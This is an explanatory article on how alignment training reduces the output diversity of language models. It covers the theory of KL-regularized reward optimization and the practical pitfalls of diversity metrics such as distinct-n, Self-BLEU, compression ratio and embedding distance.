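# Measuring lost output diversity and creative homogenization in aligned language models

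## What output diversity is and why alignment training can reduce it

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ from one another when someone samples several of them. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained a model on human preferences and had it write a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept repeating the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. Several research groups report this pattern in aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and human preferences, including preferences about safety. Homogenization is a broader term for growing similarity among texts from one model, from several models, or from people who write with a model's help.

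### Sampling and temperature

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A user therefore sees one draw, or sample, from a distribution over many possible answers. Diversity is a property of that distribution, and an evaluator can only estimate it by sampling repeatedly.

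Temperature is the usual setting for controlling variety. The sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and a temperature of 0.5 to about 99% and 1%. Raising the temperature is an imperfect fix for a model that repeats itself, because it works token by token and also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the doctor stories that Slocum and colleagues print breaks off into non-words and scraps of program code.

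### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a model whose developers have trained it only to predict text. Post-training is everything they do to it afterwards. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model first learns from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then from smaller, more selective collections. Post-training of the main models has three stages:

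- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one better and one worse.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model produce answers and reinforces those that pass a check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older method with the same goal as DPO. Developers first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

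Developers choose the order of these stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, while one branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so even a base model may have been trained on such data. Any post-training stage can include training meant specifically to reduce harmful behaviour. A drop in diversity between a base model and the finished chat model is therefore evidence about post-training as a whole, and only weak evidence about safety training alone.

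### Four places where sameness can appear

The simplest case is low within-prompt diversity, where one model responds similarly each time it gets the same prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, for a random character description 10,000 times. More than 10% of the characters had the first name Astrid.

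Across-prompt diversity is how much a model's answers to different questions vary. A model might answer the same question differently each time it is sampled, yet still open every answer to every question with the same cheerful sentence. A calculator shows the opposite pattern, because its answers vary between sums but never for the same sum.

Similarity between models is also distinct from repetition within one model. Even if two models are each repetitive, a person who consults both still gets some variety unless the models repeat the same things.

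Finally, texts by people who use models can become more alike, even when each person is happy with the help. Slocum and colleagues point to academic papers, where words typical of ChatGPT have become orders of magnitude more frequent. Measuring a model in isolation cannot establish this effect, because people choose, edit and discard its outputs.

### An early observation and its correction

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a November post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous janus, gave one of the first detailed accounts of the narrowing. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with an older base model, davinci. "Mode collapse" is a term from image generation for a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same evasive reply every time it was sampled, with many tokens above 99% probability,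 and it used much the same template when asked whether AIs are real. When asked for a random integer up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight lean towards 42.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, which was wrong at least for text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. A commenter cited OpenAI's documentation to show that the company had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. But according to another comment, those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, some of which might themselves have been trained with RLHF.

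Other researchers at Conjecture then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, reports that the fixation on 97 was gone and that, over four prompts, the base model was not consistently the most varied. They measured the entropy of the next token, which is roughly how evenly the model spreads its probability at a single step. Commenters objected that a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story at a wedding party. This is a good objection, and four prompts is also a small sample. The exchange did not settle the cause, partly because outsiders did not know what the training data contained.

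### The optimum of reward training

The theory is clearer for reinforcement learning and preference optimization. If training maximizes only expected reward, putting all probability on the highest-scoring answer is optimal. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when several answers tie for the top score, putting all probability on just one of them is still optimal, so the objective does not require the model to keep producing the others.

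Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from the model in training, π. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form:

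π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. DPO aims at the same optimum without fitting a separate reward model.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The odds between two answers a and b are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp((R(a) − R(b))/β). Take two answers that were equally likely beforehand, with rewards that differ by 0.5, and set β = 0.1. The new odds are exp(5), about 148 to 1, so 99.3% of the probability goes to one answer. The same gap gives very different results at other strengths of penalty:

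| β | Odds for the better-rewarded answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | practically 100% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning pairwise judgements into rewards, a gap of 0.5 means that only about 62 raters in 100 preferred the first answer. The trained model reproduces that split only at β = 1. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculate that at β = 0.1 an 80/20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999% probability of the majority's choice.

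They extend the argument to synonyms, saying that a model at the optimum would pick one of two equally acceptable words nearly every time. Whether it would depends on β and on how raters split. A 51/49 split becomes only 60/40 at β = 0.1 but 98/2 at β = 0.01. If raters split evenly, training doesn't change the odds between the two words.

Ties are normal with verifiable rewards, where a correct answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For example, a base model might solve a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and otherwise fail. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives about 90% to the common method, 10% to the rare one and 0.04% to wrong answers. Total variety falls sharply because wrong answers have almost disappeared, but the split between the two methods is still nine to one.

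### How general the result is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, analyzed the optimal solution to this kind of training problem. They count a solution as diverse, or multimodal, if every high-reward answer has high probability, and they identify two common settings in which the optimum is not diverse. In the first, the penalty is weak and rewards vary. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started with the same probability. In the second, rewards are equal but starting probabilities are very unequal, so a correct but unusual answer stays rare at any β. Better optimization or more computing power would not help in either setting, because the narrow distribution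 is the optimal solution.

The paper's title is stronger than its result, which holds under those conditions. In one of its examples, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model makes the lower-scoring one about 6.7 times as likely. At β ≈ 0.13, the optimal policy gives both the same probability. By the same formula, the higher-scoring answer is more likely by a factor of less than 2 at β = 0.1 and about ten billion at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues also modified the reward to raise rare good answers to the level of common ones, and report that this improved diversity in language models without loss of quality. This supports their diagnosis, because the modification changes the training target and needs no separate measure of diversity.

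*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. It presents this as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but an answer's probability can still fall to one in a million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty's role more usefully. Maximizing expected reward creates the pressure towards one answer, and the KL term only opposes it.

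Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective reduces diversity. The KL divergence is asymmetric, and the commonly used version, called reverse KL, is often said to settle on one peak of a distribution and ignore the rest. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to that tendency. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, likewise argue that a different divergence can preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that a model flexible enough to reach the optimum will match the target's shape under either version, so the more fundamental problem is a narrow target. But real training runs stop before the optimum, so the choice of divergence could still matter.

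The formula also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, the method behind text-davinci-002, which narrows output for a more direct reason. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each training prompt has a single target answer, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability one. With several different target answers per prompt, the loss would instead favour a mixture of them. If raters tend to prefer familiar text, the preference data also creates reward gaps in favour of the conventional answer.

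The arithmetic in this theory is the same whether the reward is for politeness, passing unit tests or declining to help with a weapon, so the theory is not specific to safety.

### When low variety is wanted

Some prompts, such as sums, have one correct answer, so variation in the answer is error. Refusals of dangerous requests should also be consistent. If a model refuses such a request nine times in ten, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting help at least once. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training. They accept a narrow default as useful when the model knows nothing about the user, provided that context can override it. For example, a model may suggest a recipe with meat until it learns that the user is vegan.

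Some disagreement among raters is also noise. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random. When disagreement is random, exaggerating the majority's choice works like taking a vote and can improve the answers.

Reduced diversity is a problem when several answers are good and a user needs more than one of them, or needs one that most people would not have picked. Lanchantin and colleagues give creative writing, idea generation and the design of biological sequences as examples. They add that developers train other models on model outputs, which makes those models less diverse too. Reduced diversity is also a problem on contested questions. If 55% of people favour one policy for reducing inequality and the rest are divided among three others, a model that names the first policy 99% of the time misrepresents public opinion.

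Lost diversity also makes repeated attempts at a problem less likely to succeed. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, while raters prefer classical constructions 60 to 40. If the model was equally likely to use either method before training, ten attempts would almost certainly include one with coordinates. After training to the optimum for β = 0.1, the chance is about 16%.

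Ordinary quality scores can fail to show a loss of output diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues observe that a model giving the same good answer every time can still do well on accuracy and on win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a competing one.

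## Choosing what to compare and how to draw the samples

Whether a diversity score counts as a loss depends on what the evaluator compares it with, which prompts the model received and how the evaluator sampled the model's answers. Some of these choices can double the score without any change to the model.

### The baseline

The usual baseline is the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares Olmo 3 models with their common base model on 15 tasks, using embedding distance, which measures how far apart two answers are in meaning. The average distance between answers to the same prompt was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the Think model, which reasons at length before answering, and 0.11 for the Instruct model, which answers directly.

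A gap like this reflects post-training as a whole, and it also includes variety that nobody would want back. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%, so some of the base model's variety was error.

Comparing each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the previous one narrows the effect down to one training stage, provided the evaluator knows which checkpoint came before. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model. Karouzos and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Think model was 62% less diverse than the base model, while the Instruct model was only 38% less diverse after its own fine-tuning. The Instruct stage therefore increased diversity relative to the checkpoint it started from, even though a comparison with the base model shows a loss. Comparing consecutive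 checkpoints still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, which can share a stage with other training.

To isolate the effect of safety data, developers have to train two copies from the same checkpoint with the same recipe and leave the safety data out of one. Deleting the data would also shorten the training, so it is better to replace it with ordinary examples of similar length. To test an added component, such as an output filter, they can run the same model with and without it. Karouzos and colleagues provide a partial comparison. Their Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training on different data and lost diversity at different stages, but the datasets differ in many respects at once and safety data was not the variable.

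Comparing a model with human writers can show whether its output is less varied than theirs, but not how training changed the model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) scored human and model answers with the same procedure, which is a minimum requirement for such a comparison. The result also depends on how researchers collect the human texts. In the dataset the paper used, one crowd worker wrote five different continuations of the same prompt. That worker knew the earlier continuations and was trying not to repeat them, whereas a model sampled five times has no access to its other answers. Five people writing one continuation each would better match five users who each ask the model once.

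### The prompts

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that no single notion of diversity suits all prompts. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should differ in method but not in the final answer, while two stories should differ in plot or setting and not just in vocabulary. They sorted 344 prompts into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference, and sampled five answers per prompt. Three language models then used the category's definition to judge whether each pair of answers was equivalent. The score, from 1 to 5, is the number of groups left after merging equivalent answers.

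These are the averages for two aligned models at a temperature of 1.0:

| Kind of task | Example | What should differ | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | 2.11 | 3.68 |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | The option | 3.14 | 3.43 |
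| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method | 1.27 | 4.44 |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The method or answer | 1.30 | 3.98 |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements | 1.40 | 2.51 |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint | 1.19 | 1.52 |

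GPT-4o varied more on questions with one correct answer than on creative writing. An evaluator who averaged over all prompts would therefore count factual inconsistency as diversity. Mistral has the higher score in every row, with its highest in mathematics. Jain and colleagues suggest that smaller open models vary more because they may have had less extensive alignment. Weaker ability is another plausible explanation, since a model that fails in several ways produces several different answers.

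They also tested whether asking for variety helps. When they repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a different response, it averaged 2.19 different answers on questions with one correct answer and 2.44 on creative writing. When they specified what kind of difference the task called for, the averages changed to 1.06 and 3.31. This is good evidence for their argument, though the 1.06 shows only that the answers were consistent, not that they were correct. Most of the questions with one correct answer come from SimpleQA, a test on which GPT-4o is right less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o also saw its earlier answers when writing each new one, so these numbers measure the range it can produce on request, while independent samples measure what separate users would get. A fair comparison must use the same sampling method throughout.

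In their preliminary experiments, further training with DPO or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did not collapse this kind of diversity and sometimes raised it. This seems to conflict with the losses described so far, but they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. The experiments therefore tested additional preference training and don't show what the original post-training had removed.

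### Sampling settings

The number of answers sampled per prompt limits what an evaluator can see. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 5 samples, 56% in 16 and 72% in 25. A count of different answers therefore grows with the number of samples, so two models' counts are comparable only if both were sampled the same number of times. The average distance between pairs of answers doesn't have this problem, but it is noisy when there are few samples.

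Most programs also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. If the five candidates for the next token have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 3%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p sampling keeps tokens at least min-p times as probable as the most probable one, so a min-p of 0.1 sets the cutoff here at 5% and keeps four. Truncation tends to affect a base model more than an aligned one, because a base model usually has more probability spread over unlikely tokens.

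Evaluators can sample every model at the same settings or sample each at the settings its developer recommends. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so its output was less varied than at its usual setting. Matched settings are right for measuring what training did to the model, because the sampling program treats both models' distributions alike. Evaluators who want to measure the variety users get need the recommended settings, but the difference between models then combines the effects of training and settings.

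Khoriaty and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0, which samples from the model's unaltered distribution. That makes it the most natural matched setting, but it also produces more incoherent text. Troshin and colleagues instead test several temperatures and plot diversity against accuracy. One method is then better than another if it has more diversity at the same accuracy.

The same temperature label can refer to different settings for different models. Jain and colleagues use "medium" to mean 1.0 for GPT-4o but 0.5 for Llama and Mistral, so the table above uses the Mistral results labelled "high".

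Length limits determine which part of an answer the evaluator measures. Khoriaty and colleagues stopped every answer at 100 tokens, while Jain and colleagues allowed 1,024. A 100-token limit captures a story's opening but could miss that every version ends at a wedding party. For models that write out their reasoning first, evaluators must also decide whether to count the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues removed it before computing any score, so their results describe variety only in the final answers.

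Diversity measurements also need to account for incoherent text, because random strings of characters differ from each other about as much as text can. Troshin and colleagues measured diversity only among correct answers and checked separately for noise using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Khoriaty and colleagues multiplied their diversity score by a term that falls as the text becomes less predictable. In one of their tests with artificial data, however, sets of scrambled text scored 0.29 and sets of coherent text on several themes scored 0.19, when the coherent sets should have scored higher.

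Filters of this kind can also favour aligned models. Troshin and colleagues computed perplexity with a chat model, which may well assign lower perplexity to ordinary chatbot prose than to unusual but good writing. Filtering for correctness can change which prompts are compared, because a prompt drops out when fewer than two correct answers remain. If the base model solves only the easier problems, its average covers easier problems than the aligned model's does. Comparing the two only on prompts where both have at least two correct answers removes that difference.

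### The prompt format

Developers train aligned models on conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, with special markers where the user's and assistant's turns begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces diversity. They compared the full template with the bare instruction across five aligned models and nine tasks. For six of the tasks they sampled 10 answers to each of 512 prompts, and for the other three (inventing news, recommending travel destinations and recommending books) 1,024 answers per task. All samples used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

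The bare instruction gave more diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. These are the average embedding distances for two tasks that involve writing stories:

| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, bare | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.328 | 0.420 | 0.192 | 0.385 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.392 | 0.555 |
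| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.313 | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.374 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.370 | 0.482 | 0.211 | 0.467 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.355 | 0.456 | 0.260 | 0.372 |

On ROCStory, the score at least doubled for three of the five models, with no change to their weights. Yun and colleagues also tried two intermediate formats on three of the models. One replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, and the other kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both produced less diverse output than the bare instruction. Asking for creativity inside the template increased story diversity only slightly. In a smaller Llama model, it raised the WritingPrompts score from 0.329 to 0.343, compared with 0.477 for the bare instruction.

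The extra variety came with lower accuracy on some tests. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but rose from 16% to 30% on HumanEval, a coding test. Because the diversity scores include answers of any quality, some of the gain in diversity may come from answers that drift off the task.

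It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the template and how much from the training data. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data without any template and judged its diversity to be similar to the bare-instruction results. That holds for WritingPrompts, where it scored 0.526 and the bare instruction scored 0.551. On ROCStory, however, it scored 0.398, closer to the full template's 0.365 than to the bare instruction's 0.474.

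This complicates any comparison with a base model, which normally receives bare text. Khoriaty and colleagues ran the base version of Olmo 2 that way and the later checkpoints with chat templates, so the drop they report at the first training stage reflects both new weights and a new format. Their comparisons between later stages don't have this problem. Running the aligned model with and without the template separates the two effects. The difference between the two models on bare prompts reflects the change in weights, and the difference between the aligned model's two scores reflects the template. The templated score is still closest to what most users see.

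### Answer length

Many diversity scores depend on text length. Every word in a ten-word sentence may be different, but a thousand-word text repeats "the" dozens of times, so its share of different words is lower. If post-training changes the length of a model's answers, these scores change even when the variety of ideas does not.

Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be in *Diverse, not Short*. They had models write five-sentence stories and then redraft them to be more varied, which produced 200,000 pairs per model. When they chose training pairs by the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, which here favoured the story with higher entropy, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs would learn to write shorter stories as well as more varied ones. When they required the two stories to be within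 five words of each other in length, the average difference was about one word.

Divergent semantic integration, which averages the distance in meaning between the words of a text, instead tends to favour longer texts. To correct for length bias in either direction, Deshpande and colleagues collected 800,000 stories, grouped them by word count and divided each group into ten equal bands from least to most diverse. A new story's score is its band among stories of the same length. A 60-word story and a 120-word story therefore count as equally diverse if each falls in the same band for its length. The bands come from stories by two models, so other kinds of text would need a new reference collection.

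Their scores mostly describe variety within a single story, not among several answers. But any score that divides the number of unique phrases by the total number of phrases has the same length problem. Evaluators can limit the comparison to answers of similar length, or cut all answers to the same number of words, which is easier but removes the endings. Reporting the unadjusted score is also useful, because a change in length may itself result from the training. Even the models that Deshpande and colleagues trained on length-matched pairs wrote longer stories than before.

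### Averaging over prompts

To measure within-prompt diversity, the evaluator should compute a score for each prompt and then average over prompts, as Yun and colleagues do for their embedding distances. Ten answers to a prompt form 45 pairs, so 512 prompts give 23,040 distances, but distances from the same prompt are not independent. If a prompt about dragons happens to produce similar stories, all 45 of its distances will be low.

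The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the value for all prompts of that kind, is

√((τ² + s²)/P),

where P is the number of prompts, τ is how much the true scores differ between prompts, and s is the sampling noise in one prompt's score. More answers per prompt reduce only s. Suppose τ is 0.10 and s is 0.05. With 20 prompts the standard error is 0.025, and even unlimited answers to those 20 prompts would bring it down only to 0.022. With 80 prompts and no extra answers per prompt, it falls to 0.0125.

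A bootstrap over prompts estimates this uncertainty without a formula. The evaluator randomly draws a new set of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps its scores for both models. The evaluator recomputes the average difference between the models and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. When a test has several task categories, it is better to resample within each category because some are small. Jain and colleagues had only 14 prompts for random choices, and GPT-4o's score of 3.14 had a standard error of 0.46.

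The interval covers uncertainty about prompts but not about training. Two runs of the same training recipe can produce somewhat different models, so comparing one model trained with safety data to one trained without it can't separate the effect of the data from chance differences between runs. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show how large those differences are.

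## Counting repeated words: distinct n-grams, Self-BLEU and compression

The cheapest way to compare a set of answers is to count the words and phrases they repeat. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "time is" is a 2-gram. Distinct-n is the share of different n-grams in a set:

distinct-n = unique n-grams / all n-grams.

A higher score means more varied wording, and a set with no repeats scores 1.

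Li, Galley and colleagues introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) to study chatbots that answered almost anything with "I don't know". On film dialogue, four stock replies made up 32% of their baseline chatbot's output. They divided the number of different words (distinct-1) and different word pairs (distinct-2) by the total number of words. Later work usually divides distinct-2 by the total number of word pairs instead, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

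Here are two invented sets of answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Each has 14 words.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "time is a river"; "time is a river that flows"; "time is a thief" | "time is a river"; "hours run like a stream"; "the days are flowing water" |
| Unique words | 7 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Unique word pairs | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
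| Distinct-2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Set B scores far higher on both counts, even though its three answers all compare time to flowing water, while set A has two ideas, the river and the thief. Similarly, when Li and colleagues added a step that favoured mutually different replies, they got more varied words but not more varied meanings, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

### Correcting for length

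To correct the bias of distinct-n against longer text, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by the number of different words that random drawing would produce. Suppose a vocabulary has V equally likely words. One draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, and C draws all miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. Adding up each word's chance of appearing at least once gives the expected number of different words. The expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is then

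EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where N is the number of different words in the set and C is the total number of words. Higher again means more varied.

In tests on sets of 2,000 sentences, distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences got longer. EAD, the corrected version, stayed roughly level on film subtitles and several other collections but still fell on Twitter posts. EAD also agreed with human ratings of lexical variety somewhat better than distinct-1 did.

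The correction is much weaker on small sets. With V = 30,522, the vocabulary size that Liu and colleagues suggest, 100,000 random draws would give about 29,400 different words, so EAD is 3.4 times distinct-1. At 20,000 words, the ratio is 1.36. Ten answers of 200 words each make 2,000 words, and 2,000 random draws would give about 1,936 different words, so EAD is only 3% higher than distinct-1 and falls with length in nearly the same way. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAD as length-independent, which is too strong for a handful of answers to one prompt.

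Karouzos and colleagues set V to the size of the model's own token vocabulary and average EAD over n from 1 to 5. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the correction for those ten answers would shrink to about 1%. They also cap the score at 1, which EAD can exceed in a large set because there are far more possible word pairs than words.

This weakness matters because post-training tends to lengthen answers, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out. When the sets are small, scoring the same number of n-grams from each model is a safer correction than EAD.

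### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. It takes the geometric mean of those shares for n = 1 up to a chosen maximum, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the references. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it into a diversity score by comparing each generated text with all the others in its set S:

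Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ BLEU(s, all texts in S except s).

A higher Self-BLEU means less diversity, whereas a higher distinct-n means more. With n-grams of up to two words, "time is a thief" in set A shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the other answers, so it scores √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. The average for set A is 0.78. Set B scores 0 because none of its word pairs occurs twice. Self-BLEU therefore wrongly rates set B as more diverse than set A, as distinct-n does.

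Self-BLEU depends heavily on the maximum n-gram length. A standard language model tested by Zhu and colleagues scored 0.916 with a maximum of 2 and 0.408 with a maximum of 5. The number of answers also matters, because each added answer is another place to find a match. Many programs add a small correction because a single zero term would make the geometric mean zero, and this makes scores from different programs harder to compare.

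*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that Self-BLEU's computing time grows with the square of the number of texts. This is manageable for ten answers to a prompt but becomes an obstacle for a large collection. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites work that found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse in an older family of text generators.

### Compression ratio

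File compression offers a faster count of repetition. A program such as gzip replaces a string it has already met with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The evaluator joins all the answers into one file and computes

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

A higher ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) inverts the ratio in its prose description, but its formula and results use this version.

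The order of the answers can affect the result because gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words of English. Answers to the same prompt should therefore be placed together. Compression is unsuitable for very short sets such as A and B, because the fixed overhead of a compressed file may cancel any saving.

Evaluators can also replace every word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) before compressing. "Time is a river" and "love is a battle" then become the same sequence, so this version detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ.

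### Which scores to report

Shaib and colleagues compared these scores and several others on news summaries by six instruction-tuned models, using 500 articles from each of two datasets. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most scores based on unique words or n-grams, so reporting all of them adds little. Self-BLEU was only weakly related to the compression ratio, and self-repetition was moderately related to the other scores. To compute self-repetition, the evaluator takes each four-word sequence in a text, counts how many other texts contain it, adds up the counts, takes the logarithm of one plus the total, and averages the results over all texts. Set A scores 0.46 and set B scores 0.

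They recommend reporting four scores: the compression ratio, the compression ratio for parts of speech, self-repetition and Self-BLEU. They advise against a similarity score based on BERTScore, which compares words through a language model's internal representations, because it barely differed between human and model text. These recommendations are sensible for large collections, but the evidence comes from one summary per article, so it concerns diversity across prompts. The scores might overlap more or less when applied to several answers to one prompt.

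They also insist on reporting average length alongside any of these scores. Their results for one of the datasets show why:

| Text | Average words | Compression ratio, full text | Compression ratio, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2 summaries | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

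On the full texts, journalists' articles look more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries. When Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article, the journalists' articles were slightly less repetitive than GPT-4's summaries. Llama-2 went from less repetitive than StableLM to by far the most repetitive. Stock openings could explain Llama-2's change, since cutting keeps only the start of each summary. Self-BLEU had a low correlation with length, but it was also close to zero for most of the models, so there was little variation that could correlate with length.

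Cutting to equal length is awkward for a public ranking, because a new model with shorter answers changes everyone's scores.

### Words, grammar and meaning

If varied wording went together with varied meaning, word counts could stand in for more expensive measurements. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, tested six model families on five tasks with 10,000 prompts each, taking one output per prompt. For lexical diversity they averaged distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 over a random draw of 40,000 n-grams, which keeps longer outputs from contributing more n-grams. For syntactic diversity they drew a tree of the grammatical relations in each sentence and measured how much the trees differed. For semantic diversity they used embedding distance, divided by two. All scores here are out of 100, and the range covers the six instruction-tuned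 models:

| Task | Lexical, human | Lexical, models | Syntactic, human | Syntactic, models | Semantic, human | Semantic, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 59.0 | 52.3–56.9 | 65.4 | 52.6–58.1 | 44.9 | 41.9–43.9 |
| Dialogue | 40.3 | 40.7–50.5 | 72.0 | 60.2–69.9 | 44.4 | 45.3–46.7 |
| News summaries | 59.0 | 61.8–65.6 | 46.3 | 33.9–56.9 | 47.3 | 43.9–46.7 |
| Translation | 61.2 | 57.2–59.4 | 56.4 | 47.7–57.7 | 42.5 | 42.2–44.0 |

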